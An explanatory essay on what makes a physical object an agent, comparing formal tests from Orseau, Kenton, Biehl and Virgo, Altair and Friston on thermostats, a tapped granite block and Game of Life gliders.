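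In November 2025, *Passive acoustic logic via topology-optimized waveguides* presented designs for AND and exclusive-or gates made of solid aluminium with holes placed by a computer. The calculated wave patterns gave the right answer for every combination of inputs. Some waves also travelled backwards into channels that should have been quiet, so in a larger circuit the output of one gate might disturb the gates before it.

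*Thermoelastic wave-based logic for mechanically cognitive materials* (2025) reports measurements on a real solid that can act as an AND or an OR gate. The output region moved by an average of 2.2 nanometres in the AND case and 27 nanometres in the OR case, which is a clear difference between 0 and 1. The output was stronger with both inputs on than with one. However, the material weakened the vibrations passing through it, so if several gates were connected in a chain, the difference between 0 and 1 would shrink at each gate.

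A material that works well as a single gate can still be unsuitable for a large circuit unless something restores the signals between gates, as ordinary electronics does. Neural networks tolerate small errors better than logic circuits do, which is one reason many researchers now train materials as networks instead of building them into gates.

Momeni and colleagues divide physical neural networks into two kinds. The first kind copies each mathematical operation of an ordinary network, for example using a grid of electronic components to multiply a list of numbers by a table of weights. The second kind, which includes the titanium plate, uses whatever transformation the material naturally performs. This kind may be faster and use less energy, but it is often unclear what features a material needs to approximate every function.

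The review describes the field as "a niche research area with small-scale laboratory demonstrations". According to the review, physical networks could one day run AI models a thousand times larger than current ones, but only "with enough research". No training method for these networks has yet matched the scale and performance of backpropagation on digital computers. Saving energy also means using weaker signals, which are harder to tell apart from noise.

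Physics-aware training can save time or energy only when the finished network is in use, because the training needs a digital model. Wright and colleagues therefore expect such networks to supplement general-purpose computers, not replace them. They also discuss hardware that would do all its own learning, which would suit tasks that need frequent retraining. Such a device would change its responses as it ran, whereas the titanium plate needs a computer to set its numbers.

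## Deciding whether an object with known inputs and outputs is an agent

The titanium plate that sorted handwritten digits had clear inputs and outputs and did part of a computation, but hardly anyone would call it an agent. A thermostat is a harder case because it seems to act for a simple purpose. Even after we settle which variables are an object's inputs and outputs, as in the usual loop between policy and environment, we still need to know whether the object chooses its outputs to bring about some result.

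### What a rock "wants"

Economists often describe a rational agent as one that maximises utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. We could therefore ask whether there is anything that an object's behaviour maximises. Unfortunately, there always is. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah shows how to find a utility function for any policy. If *h* is the history so far and *a* is an action, let

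*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

The policy then earns 1 at every step, and anything that ever acts differently earns less. For a rock on a hillside, *U* is 1 when the rock lies still, so we could say that it "wants" to lie still. If a flood comes, the history includes it, and *U* is 1 when the rock rolls away. The tapped block also maximises such a utility function. Over ten taps it earns ten points for making the sounds that granite makes, and a block that stayed silent once would earn nine.

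Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and a program that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise a utility function, but neither seems to have a goal. So learning that an object maximises some utility function doesn't help us decide whether it has goals.

One reply is that this construction lets utility depend on whole histories, when it should depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. This restriction would exclude some behaviour. For example, someone who keeps paying to swap *A* for *B*, *B* for *C*, and *C* for *A* again looks irrational if they care only about which item they hold, but not if they prefer *B* at one time and *C* at the next. The restriction doesn't exclude the rock's behaviour, because "the rock is here" describes the world at a moment. It also excludes nothing if the utility function can give every state the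 same value, because any behaviour maximizes such a function.

Shah was responding to "coherence arguments", according to which anything that avoids plainly self-defeating choices must act as if it maximised expected utility. People had used these arguments to claim that a very intelligent AI system would pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also disagrees with Shah, arguing in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence still pushes advanced AI towards having goals. Shah grants that something with an explicitly stored utility function would usually pursue goals, because it could only store a fairly simple function.

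Looking inside an object may not settle whether it is an agent. One proposal defines an agent as something that considers several possible outputs, predicts what each would lead to and picks the one it prefers. A planet doesn't appear to do this, but someone could insist that it "could" go elsewhere if other planets had different masses, and that it "should" go where gravity takes it. People are made of matter that obeys the same laws, so a theory that attributes preferences to people but not to planets and rocks needs a precise reason for the distinction.

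Physicists can describe an orbit as the path for which a quantity called the action is usually smallest, but this doesn't mean the planet prefers a small action. A planet that wanted to be a whale, and could do nothing about it, would follow the same orbit. Conversely, someone who has just died affects the world no more than a tree does, but the structure of their brain may still record what they wanted.

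Another suggestion is to start with a guess about an object's preferences and refine it by studying the object. Many guesses might lead to the same answer for a person, whereas the answer for a rock would depend on the guess. The idea is attractive but needs an exact method for refining the guess. Several researchers have instead proposed formal tests that we can apply to the tapped block and the thermostat.

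### Comparing a rule with a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described two ways to predict what a thing will do. From the "physical stance", we use its materials and the laws of physics. From the "intentional stance", we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this distinction into a calculation that compares two kinds of description. A "device" description gives the outputs directly as a function of the inputs. Under an "agent" description, the object has a goal and usually does whatever best serves it.

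Let *M*_d be the probability of the observed outputs if the object is a device, averaged over all the devices under consideration, and let *M*_g be the same for agents. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes's rule gives

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_d + *M*_g)

A falling stone counts as a device, because if we say that it "wants to reach the ground", we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the board game Go, counts as an agent. "It wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well, while a direct description would be a huge list of numbers. Dennett thought the thermostat was about the simplest artefact we could reasonably treat as an agent.

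Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be to reach any one of the balloons, while a device could respond only to its last move and the cell in front of it. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the device description was hundreds of millions of times more probable than the agent description. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description was about 940 times more probable. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

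We can do a similar calculation by hand for a thermostat. Suppose it runs for ten rounds, with the room below the set temperature in five and above it in five. The thermostat heats the room in all five cold rounds and in none of the warm ones.

For the device description, we don't know in advance how likely the thermostat is to turn the heat on in each condition, so we give every probability from 0 to 1 equal weight. The chance of five identical responses is then 1/6. For both conditions together, *M*_d is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, or about 0.028.

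For the agent description, suppose there are three equally likely goals, and the agent fails to take the best action at some unknown rate, again with equal weight on every value from 0 to 1:

| Goal | Best action | Chance of the ten outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stay near the set temperature | Heat only when cold | 1/11 |
| Be as warm as possible | Always heat | 1/2,772 |
| Be as cold as possible | Never heat | 1/2,772 |

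The average is about 0.031, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent is about 52 percent. This fits Dennett's view of the thermostat as a borderline case.

The tapped block can follow the same rule with different labels. Suppose it makes a loud sound after each of five hard taps and a quiet sound after each of five soft ones, and the microphone makes no errors. *M*_d is again 1/36. Let the three possible goals be making loud sounds, making quiet sounds and receiving gentle taps. The outputs are poor evidence for the first two goals, as they were for the goals of constant warmth or cold. If the experimenter taps according to a fixed list, the sounds can't affect the taps, so an agent that wanted gentle taps would have no reason to prefer either sound. If that agent chose sounds at random, it would produce these ten with probability 1/1,024. The probability that the block is an agent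 is then about 2 percent.

However, if we replace the goal of gentle taps with "make the sound match the tap", the probability rises to 52 percent, even though the granite has made the same ten sounds. The result depends on which goals we consider, and this one seems invented to fit the block. Shah's utility function is an extreme example of such a goal.

Giving longer descriptions less weight limits such tailor-made goals. If a description of *n* bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, a goal that merely lists what the object does in every situation gains nothing over a direct list of its outputs. The weighting also limits the advantage of describing an object by its goal, because any agent can be described as a device by adding one fixed program that computes the best action for a given goal. The device description is therefore longer by at most the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest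 also penalising descriptions that take a long time to run, but if the penalty leaves out the time agents spend planning, nearly everything can instead look like an agent. They conclude that the probability that an object is an agent is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows.

We can also build the thermostat's rule out of billiard balls with a single Fredkin gate. One data line is always empty and the other always has a ball. When the room is too warm, a ball on the control line sends the data signals straight through, and no ball reaches the heater's line. When the room is too cold, the control line is empty, so the signals swap and a ball turns the heater on. The operator launches fresh balls in each round, so errors don't build up from round to round. The inputs and outputs are the same as before, so the probability is still 52 percent.

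### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that a test like Orseau's, which considers only what an object actually does, might mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They also point out that when an object has only a few possible behaviours, a direct description is already so short that describing a goal instead can't be shorter.

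Kenton and colleagues propose instead that an agent is something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would choose different prices if it learned that its customers had become more careful with money. The rock would not change size if the pipe were wider. This condition concerns what an object would have done if its outputs had led to other results, whereas Chalmers's counterfactual condition concerned what it would have done with other inputs.

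Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse goes left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

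and if it chooses left, it is 0.3. An experimenter could move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. In both cases, a mouse that learned of the change would start choosing left.

To state this exactly, Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables describe what happens in one trial, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a "mechanism variable" that describes how it comes about. For position, this is the slipperiness of the ice. For the cheese, it is how often the cheese is on each side. For the choice, it is the mouse's policy. An experimenter can then look for an agent as follows:

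1. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and see whether the policy changes once the mouse has had time to learn.
2. Repeat this with the corresponding variable cut off from everything it normally affects. If the policy still responds, the mouse cares about that variable for its own sake.
3. Repeat it with the mouse's choice cut off from its effects. If the policy still responds, the response can't be a way of bringing anything about.

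The cheese passes the test because the mouse's policy responds to where the cheese is likely to be, and stops responding if the mouse's choice no longer affects where the mouse goes. Position fails at step 2 because the mouse would ignore the ice if getting the cheese no longer depended on position. The mouse therefore cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. The method labels the choice a decision and the cheese a utility.

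Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right answer under certain assumptions, including that every agent chooses the best policy after every change and that only decisions respond to changes in the way described. Without these assumptions, the method can wrongly classify other things as decisions.

We can apply the test to the thermostat by replacing the heater with a cooler. The thermostat still turns the cooler on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have reversed the switch if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to earn more reward. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy,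 but the finished policy generally wouldn't change without further training.

The tapped block also fails, because the sound it makes never depends on the sound's effects. It still fails if we include its creation, because the magma would have cooled into granite whatever anyone later did with the sound. The billiard-ball thermostat gets the same result as the ordinary one. Its mirrors would stay where they are if the output had different effects, but the person who placed them would have placed them differently.

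If we include the creation process, two physically identical objects can differ in whether they are part of an agent. If mirrors fell off a lorry and formed the same gate by chance, the gate would not be part of an agent, because no designer would have rearranged them. A stone that a plumber picks to block a pipe is part of an agent, but an identical stone that rolls into the pipe is not. Including the creation process may be reasonable if we want to know where a purpose came from, but it is less helpful for predicting what a gate or a stone will do next.

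It is also unclear what counts as a change of policy. Suppose a thermostat records whether the room gets warmer when it turns the heater on, and reverses its rule if the room gets colder. We could say that it adapts its policy and is therefore an agent by itself, or that it has one fixed policy, "reverse after a failure", which takes the history into account. Kenton and colleagues separate the two by treating a change of mechanism as one that lasts over many trials, and measuring the policy after it has settled, but someone still has to decide where one trial ends and the next begins.

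A commenter on a blog post also titled *Discovering Agents* similarly objects that there is no clear line between ordinary variables and mechanism variables. If nobody can change a mechanism or observe it separately, it may exist only in the model. The post accepts that whether something is a decision depends on which variables the modeller chooses.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives an example in which the procedure finds an agent in a model that includes the mechanism variables but not in one that leaves them out, though the two are essentially the same causal model. The paper also objects to the yes-or-no answer and proposes a continuous measure of how goal-directed a system is.

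### Reading states as beliefs

A person who takes an umbrella because of a wrong forecast is acting sensibly on a false belief. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) allow for this by asking whether an object's behaviour fits some set of beliefs and goals, even if the beliefs are false. They model the object as a machine with inputs, internal states and outputs, in which the current state alone determines the output.

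A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard kind of decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the state of the world directly. Each action affects the next state, and the decision-maker then receives an observation that gives some information about that state. The goal is to maximise reward over time. Because the state is hidden, the best action depends on how probable each possible state is.

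To read the machine as an agent, we need an interpretation map, which assigns to each internal state *m* a belief *ψ*(*m*), meaning a probability for each hidden state. The map has to meet two conditions:

- If the machine is in state *m* and receives input *i*, its next state must represent the belief that Bayes's rule gives when we update *ψ*(*m*) on *i*.
- In every state, the machine's output must be the best action for the belief that the state represents.

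Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with such a decision problem. The hidden states and rewards don't need to exist outside the interpretation.

The thermostat meets both conditions. We interpret the switch being on as certainty that the room is too cold, and its being off as certainty that the room is too warm. Each new temperature reading moves the switch to the state that represents the correct belief. For the goal, suppose the thermostat scores one point for each round in which it heats a cold room or doesn't heat a warm one. It scores a point every round, so no other behaviour could do better.

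Replacing the heater with a cooler doesn't change whether the thermostat has a consistent interpretation. On Biehl and Virgo's account, that depends only on the machine and not on its surroundings. The thermostat now has a false model of the room, but its actions are still the best ones according to that model. Even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which its states influence the world, although the influence exists only in the interpretation.

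The billiard-ball thermostat also qualifies as an agent, because we can read a ball on the heater's line as the belief that the room is cold. The exact positions of the other balls don't matter, because the map can assign the same belief to many physical states. The tapped block with its microphone qualifies too. A report of "hard" represents the belief that the last tap was hard, and the goal is to make the report match the tap.

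The conditions do rule out some interpretations. Suppose we interpret the thermostat as tracking whether a window is open. The sensor reads "cold" 80 percent of the time if the window is open and 20 percent of the time if it is shut, and open and shut are equally likely at the start. After one "cold" reading, the probability that the window is open is 80 percent. After two, it is about 94 percent. The switch is on in both cases, and one state can't represent both beliefs, so this interpretation fails.

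The block that keeps a scratch for every tap avoids this problem. If hard taps stand for "cold" readings, we can assign a probability of 80 percent to a record of one long scratch, 94 percent to a record of two, and the correct probability to every other record. The scratches then count as correctly updated beliefs about the window, or about anything else the taps might be evidence for. But whoever writes the map has to calculate all these probabilities with Bayes's rule, just as someone had to count the scratches to find out whether their number was odd. Biehl and Virgo's conditions don't limit how complicated the map can be.

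Any machine can also be read as solving a decision problem with one hidden state and the same reward for every action, because the belief never changes and every action is equally good. The useful question is therefore which interesting problems a machine can be read as solving, and how much of the solution is in the map. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as an example of a possible answer, and say that other choices would lead to other notions of agent. Their definition requires exact use of Bayes's rule, so it excludes anything that updates its beliefs only approximately, as people presumably do.

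Later work in the same programme has moved away from internal states. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) attributes goals and beliefs to stochastic processes, which unfold partly at random. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), interprets only behaviour that an outside observer can see. On that approach, if the outputs of a metal thermostat and a billiard-ball one always match, the two must be classified the same way, whatever happens inside them.

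### What the verdicts depend on

| Object | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Biehl and Virgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapped block | 2 or 52 percent, depending on the goals considered | Not an agent | Qualifies with a suitable decision problem |
| Thermostat | 52 percent | Only with its designers | Qualifies |
| Billiard-ball thermostat | 52 percent | Only with its designers | Qualifies |

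None of these results depends directly on what the object is made of, so replacing metal with billiard balls changes none of them, provided the balls follow the rule reliably. Orseau and colleagues' result depends only on the inputs and outputs someone chose to record and on the goals and devices the observer considers. Biehl and Virgo's also depends on how the machine's internal states change.

What an object is made of can indirectly affect the result of Kenton and colleagues' test, because some materials adapt and others don't. A thermostat made of living cells might change its behaviour after the heater is replaced, while a strip of metal wouldn't. The test still depends on whether the object adapts, and a metal machine with enough memory could also do that.

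All three tests need someone to specify the object's inputs and outputs beforehand. For example, if we counted the experimenter as part of the block, the combined object would have different outputs and would adapt when the effects of those outputs changed.

### Whether acting like an agent requires a model of the world

Many people imagine that an agent has a particular internal structure. The web page *Agent* lists a boundary, input and output channels, a model of the world, a representation of values, and a way of choosing actions based on the model and values, such as planning. The agent structure problem, which John Wentworth posed in 2022, is to determine when behaving like an agent implies having such a structure.

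Informally, an object that reliably brings about a certain outcome in many different environments often seems to need some kind of model. An action that helps in one environment may do harm in another, so the object must use its observations to find out which environment it is in and act accordingly.

Good performance is stronger evidence that an object is an agent when the environments are many and varied. A thermostat keeps a room near the set temperature with a two-line rule and no model. In a maze without loops, anything that follows the left wall will eventually get out, even with no map or plan. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair therefore proposes running every policy in every environment of a diverse class, discarding the policies that perform badly, and checking whether the rest have the structure of an agent.

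Look-up tables are an obvious problem. For any policy that does well over a limited time, there is a table that lists every possible sequence of observations and the action the policy would take after each one. The table behaves exactly like the policy but contains no model, values or planning.

Such tables are very long. With two possible observations per round, a table for ten rounds needs 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 rows, and one for 300 rounds needs more than 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Altair suggests limiting the length of a policy's description, which would exclude the table but might allow a shorter policy that behaves the same way. The shorter policy's structure would be whatever makes its shorter description possible.

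The length limit can't be too strict, because no very short program does well in a wide range of environments. Altair sets it no lower than the length of a policy with full agent structure. Under the hoped-for theorem, policies must have more agent structure the longer they run, the closer they come to ideal performance and the shorter their descriptions are. For an AI model, the theorem might give a minimum degree of agent structure based on the model's size, running time and performance.

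Altair doesn't yet call this a conjecture, because nobody has defined "degree of agent structure" or several of its other terms. It might also be false, and Altair would be equally excited by a proof that some policies perform robustly well without any agent structure. Testing policies in new environments is another way to exclude tables, because a finite table may have no row for a new observation, while an agent might still cope.

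Several proposed counterexamples affect distant parts of the world without having a model or a plan. One is a nuclear bomb, which reliably changes everything within a large area. But the rubble can end up in an enormous number of arrangements, whereas an agent steers the world towards a small set of outcomes. The bomb also does the same thing in any surroundings.

A virus can make millions of people cough, which is a more specific outcome, but the virus doesn't plan it. One reply is that a virus that never changes doesn't achieve this effect robustly, because it will fail once people develop immunity or a vaccine. If it evolves to get round these defences, we have to consider the whole evolving population instead of a single virus.

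A computer could also run a short script that uses a security flaw to take over thousands of other machines. The script would work only until someone fixed the flaw, whereas a planner could look for another one. A computer is very unlikely to contain such a script by chance, so we might include the programmer, who, unlike the script, has a model of the world, as Kenton and colleagues do with the thermostat's designers. But it is not clear where to stop, because a random collection of atoms is even less likely to form a programmer than a script.

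Natural selection is the hardest of these cases. It produces organisms that reshape new environments, and it overcomes obstacles that a fixed policy could not. We could say that its model of the world is in the organisms' DNA and that it plans only one generation ahead. Whether this makes it an agent depends on how loosely we use the words "model" and "plan".

In a factory that evolves robots, each day a computer keeps the robots that collected the most material and builds slightly altered copies of them. Neither the robots nor the computer plans ahead. To speed this up, an engineer could train a program on the robots' video recordings to predict how new designs would perform, and search for designs with good predictions. The factory would then do the same job using an explicit model and an explicit search. This suggests that a model and search may help get results efficiently without being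 necessary for them.

Even a system that plans may not have a model that anyone could find by inspecting the system. A program could start with a rough plan and repeatedly improve it a little, each time testing it against a few possible versions of the world and then discarding those versions. It could arrive at the same plan as a program that built a single detailed model first, but its memory would never contain its overall picture of the world. It would probably need more computation, so a theorem might still show that the most efficient planners keep the model and the planning separate.

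An object can also have the right structure for an agent without acting like one. Someone could install a general-purpose program for modelling and planning on a laptop and connect it to a camera and a robot arm. If the program had to search through every possible world, it would be far too slow to do anything of interest, and the arm would barely move.

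## Finding inputs and outputs when nobody has marked the boundary

The formal tests of agency begin with a list of an object's inputs and outputs. A thermostat's designers can give us this list. If we came across the same thermostat as an unlabelled arrangement of balls on a large table, we would have to find its inputs and outputs ourselves, and it isn't obvious that it would have any.

Suppose nobody launches balls onto the table after the start. Some balls make up a room that can be cold or warm, others make up a heater, and a Fredkin gate turns the heater on when the room is cold. The starting positions then determine whether a ball is on the gate's control line at any later time. No variable is free in Willems's sense, and nobody is outside the table to intervene.

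Biehl and Polani's *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) describes the same difficulty for actions. Philosophers usually say that an individual makes its actions happen, whereas other events happen to it. But if fixed laws govern everything in a world, no object in it can make anything happen beyond what the laws already bring about. The same problem arises if the laws involve chance, because they still fix the probabilities.

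### Comparing possible histories

The way out is to compare many possible histories of the table instead of looking at only one. The crude thermostat from earlier, together with its room, has four possible starting states:

| Room at the start | Switch at the start | Switch after one round |
|---|---|---|
| cold | off | on |
| cold | on | on |
| warm | off | off |
| warm | on | off |

In each history, the starting state determines what the switch will do. But across the histories in which the switch is off at the start, it turns on if the room is cold and stays off if the room is warm. Whether the switch turns on depends on the room's temperature, so we can call the temperature an input even though nobody is free to set it.

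Wolpert also sorted the possible histories of the world into groups, but allowed any pair of groupings to serve as input and output. Here, we keep the object the same and vary only what is around it, so the output has to really depend on the input.

We still have to decide which histories to compare. If we consider only one, which starts with a cold room and the switch off, nothing varies and the switch has no input. We also have to recognise the same object in different histories, which is easy for a gate with fixed mirrors but much harder for an object that moves.

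### What a glider can survive

The standard example of a moving pattern comes from the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway invented. Each cell of a square grid is on or off and has eight neighbours. An off cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, an on cell stays on if two or three are, and every other cell is off at the next step.

A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that fits in a three-by-three square. After four steps, the same pattern reappears one cell further along a diagonal. The cells don't move, so a glider is made of different cells at different times, much as a moving wave is made of different water.

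Biehl explains in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* why no fixed division can split the grid into two machines, one for the glider and one for everything else, with each machine's outputs serving as the other's inputs. The division would have to appear when a glider forms and disappear when the glider breaks up. It would also need a rule that gives the glider's state for each state of the whole grid. But one grid can contain a glider at the top left and another at the bottom right that looks exactly as the first will look in seventeen steps. The grid then contains two different states of what should be the same glider, and the rule can give only one of them.

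Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, starts from the pattern instead. A glider needs the cells next to its on cells to be off, so Beer counts those off cells as part of it. Another 24 cells surround this larger pattern, and each can be on or off, which gives 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible surroundings. Beer had a computer try all of them on the wedge and the rocket, his names for the two basic forms that a glider normally alternates between as it travels.

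Nearly all the surroundings destroy the glider within one step. The wedge survives 72,440 of them, or 0.43 percent, and the rocket survives 22,496, or 0.13 percent. The ones that it survives fall into six classes according to what they do:

| Form now | What happens to the glider | Number of surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | Continues as usual | 8,320 |
| Wedge | Stays a wedge and keeps its direction of travel | 21,112 |
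| Wedge | Becomes a rocket and reverses direction, keeping its handedness | 34,816 |
| Wedge | Becomes a rocket and reverses direction, as its own mirror image | 8,192 |
| Rocket | Continues as usual | 15,456 |
| Rocket | Stays a rocket and turns through a right angle | 7,040 |

We can work out each class from the rules of the game. For the mirror-image reversal to work, one off cell at the edge of the wedge must stay off. It has three on neighbours inside the glider, which would turn it on at the next step, so its one neighbour outside the glider must be on, making four. Another cell that must stay off has two on neighbours, so its outside neighbour must be off. Continuing like this fixes seven of the 24 surrounding cells and leaves four possible patterns for six others. The remaining eleven can each be on or off, which gives 4 × 2¹¹ = 8,192 surroundings.

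Two surroundings in the same class leave the glider in the same state, so that state doesn't show which one the glider encountered. There are four classes for a wedge that survives a step, so it can receive at most 2 bits from its surroundings. A rocket can receive at most 1 bit.

The number of classes depends on what we count as a state of the glider. Beer counts sixteen states, because each of the glider's two forms can face four ways and be left- or right-handed. But a glider cannot detect its own orientation or handedness. If we ignore both, only two states and four classes remain.

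Beer was applying a theory by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They called a system "autopoietic", or self-producing, if its processes produce the components that keep those processes going, as in a living cell. *Plural Embodiment(s) of Mind* quotes their claim that autopoietic machines "do not have inputs or outputs". On their view, outside events can only disturb such a system, and the result depends as much on the system as on the disturbance. For example, all 21,112 surroundings that turn a wedge into a new wedge travelling in the same direction would destroy a rocket.

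An ordinary automaton with inputs behaves this way too. An input of 1 sent the two-state machine to B if it was in A, and to A if it was in B. Beer describes the glider with a function that gives its next state for each present state and class of surroundings, and *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* calls the glider a "nonautonomous dynamical system", which is another name for an open system. So it seems reasonable to say that a glider has inputs. They are determined by what the pattern can survive and how it responds, rather than by a designer's list, as a calculator's keys are.

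### Surroundings that obey the same rules

Beer's computer set each of the glider's surroundings directly. In a closed grid, the whole grid, including the glider, determines the surroundings at the next step. Beer therefore also placed each of the 72,440 survivable surroundings around a wedge in an otherwise empty grid and let everything run. Only 4,458 of the gliders survived a second step, 2,362 survived five steps, and 2,241 survived more than ten.

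An experimenter who could reset the surroundings at every step could steer a glider from any of its sixteen states to any other in at most four steps. In these runs, however, every glider that lasted beyond the second step continued as usual. A glider could handle many more input sequences than the grid will produce.

Two gliders alone on a grid cannot influence each other without at least one of them breaking up. A glider can change course and survive only if cells are on in at least two separate places around it, and another glider can touch it in only one. Beer found a case in which two gliders changed each other's course and both survived, but it needed extra cells to be on nearby.

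Somebody outside Ashby's machine moved its lever. On a closed grid, a glider's inputs come from the rest of the grid. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) analyses grids small enough to work this out completely. One diagram shows how the glider responds to its surroundings, another shows how the surroundings respond to the glider, and together they determine every life the glider can have. Each life is also a path through a single diagram of the whole grid, which has no inputs, so describing the glider with inputs is consistent with describing the whole grid without them.

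Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) later found the same classes without testing every surrounding, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. They started from a network of 352 small processes, each of which turns one cell on, turns it off or leaves it unchanged. They also found that the cells on which a glider's survival depends change from one transition to the next, so we can't give a fixed list of its input cells.

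### Perception and action without free choice

Biehl and Polani turn this approach into definitions for patterns in any world of this kind, including worlds with chance. To find what a pattern perceives, they fix its past and consider all the surroundings it could have now. They group together surroundings that give the same probabilities for the pattern's next step, and each group is one perception. Biehl's thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), presents this as an extension of Beer's classes.

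Their definition of an action reverses the comparison. A pattern acts if, in another possible history, a different pattern occupies the same cells with exactly the same surroundings and differs from it at the next step. Because the surroundings are identical in both histories, they can't be used to predict which of the two will happen.

The thermostat has two perceptions, "cold" and "warm". But it never acts, because in a cold room the switch will be on after one round whether it started on or off. For a pattern that always occupies the same place, Biehl and Polani prove that it acts at some time only if

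*H*(*M*′ | *E*) > 0

where *E* is the state of the surroundings at that time, *M*′ is the pattern's next state, and *H* measures how uncertain *M*′ is to someone who knows *E*. For the thermostat, this uncertainty is zero.

The tapped block does act by this definition. Suppose someone tapped it a moment ago, and the vibration is inside the granite but hasn't yet reached the far face. In another possible history, nobody tapped it, but the air, the bench and the experimenter are in exactly the same state now. The far face will move in one history and stay still in the other. (We have to allow histories in which the surroundings have lost every trace of the tap.)

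Under this definition, a granite block acts and a simple thermostat doesn't, which seems odd. An object acts if its next state depends on something inside it, and the simple thermostat's next state depends only on the room's temperature. A thermostat that kept its present setting between 19 and 21 degrees would act at 20 degrees, because its next setting would depend on its present one.

Biehl and Polani don't claim that their definition identifies agents. They accept that it counts random events as actions, and they leave goals to future work. The definition also depends on a list of the patterns that count as entities, which they suggest taking from another theory, such as autopoiesis. Autopoiesis wouldn't exclude stones. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer found that a motionless square of four on cells is autopoietic too. But if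 the list contains only squares that stay where they are, such a square has just one possible next state, so it has a single perception and never acts, unlike the glider. Granite can't be excluded in the same way because it has far more internal states.

### Markov blankets

Another approach is to find the boundary statistically. Someone who knew everything that happened at the surface of the granite could learn nothing more about its interior by studying the hammer, because the hammer affects the interior only through the surface. A set of variables that separates an inside from an outside in this way is called a Markov blanket. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has built a theory on this idea, and his *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) attempts to cover every "thing" that we can tell apart from other things statistically.

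Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, divide the world into external, sensory, active and internal states. Each kind of state may depend on only three of the four kinds:

| States | What their rate of change may depend on | In the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| External, *η* | *η*, *s*, *a* | Room |
| Sensory, *s* | *η*, *s*, *a* | Thermometer |
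| Active, *a* | *s*, *a*, *μ* | Heater |
| Internal, *μ* | *s*, *a*, *μ* | Switch |

Each kind of state also receives random disturbances, independent of those affecting the other kinds. The sensory and active states together form the blanket. No rule in the table contains both *η* and *μ*, so the probability of a complete history is a product of factors that never contain both. Once we know the histories of *s* and *a*, the product splits into one part for the outside and one for the inside, so the history of either side gives us no further information about the other.

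Friston and colleagues call an object with internal states a "particle" if it meets some further conditions. They call a particle without active states "inert", and give the interior of a black hole as an example. Nobody outside an inert particle could tell what its internal states were doing, so they say that their theory doesn't support panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind.

The table doesn't clearly classify a stone as inert, even though a stone moves only when something pushes it. We can treat the granite block as a set of thin nested shells, each of which pushes only on its neighbours. The outermost shell is sensory because the hammer strikes it. The next shell is active because the interior pushes on it and the hammer doesn't touch it. Everything further in is internal. If the random disturbances in the shells are independent, the granite fits the table and has active states,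 so it isn't inert.

Calling the stone inert by ignoring the interior's effect on the surface would leave out what the microphone picks up. If we instead described the stone as a single rigid body with only a position and a velocity, it would have no separate interior, so it would not be a particle.

The theory draws another distinction that fits common sense better. Active states influence internal ones directly in an "ordinary" particle, but only through the senses in a "strange" one. The granite is ordinary because its active shell pushes directly back on the interior. A thermostat has the layout of a strange particle because the heater affects the switch only by warming the room and then the thermometer, though Friston and colleagues also require random disturbances to be negligible. They suggest that strange particles may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour, though calling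 a thermostat sentient would be an overstatement.

### Beliefs inside granite

Friston and colleagues also say that the internal states of a particle look as if they infer what happens outside. The history of the particle's surface determines the most likely history of its interior and is also evidence about the outside. If different surface histories always produce different interior histories, we can use each interior history as a label for a probability distribution over outside events.

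They define that distribution, *q*, as the correct one given the surface history. A quantity called the variational free energy then measures how well the internal states do:

free energy = (mismatch between *q* and the correct distribution) + (improbability of the particle's own history)

Since *q* is correct by definition, the mismatch is zero and free energy equals the improbability of the particle's own history. The most likely internal history minimises this improbability, so the internal states minimise free energy. Friston and colleagues call the proof "straightforward by construction".

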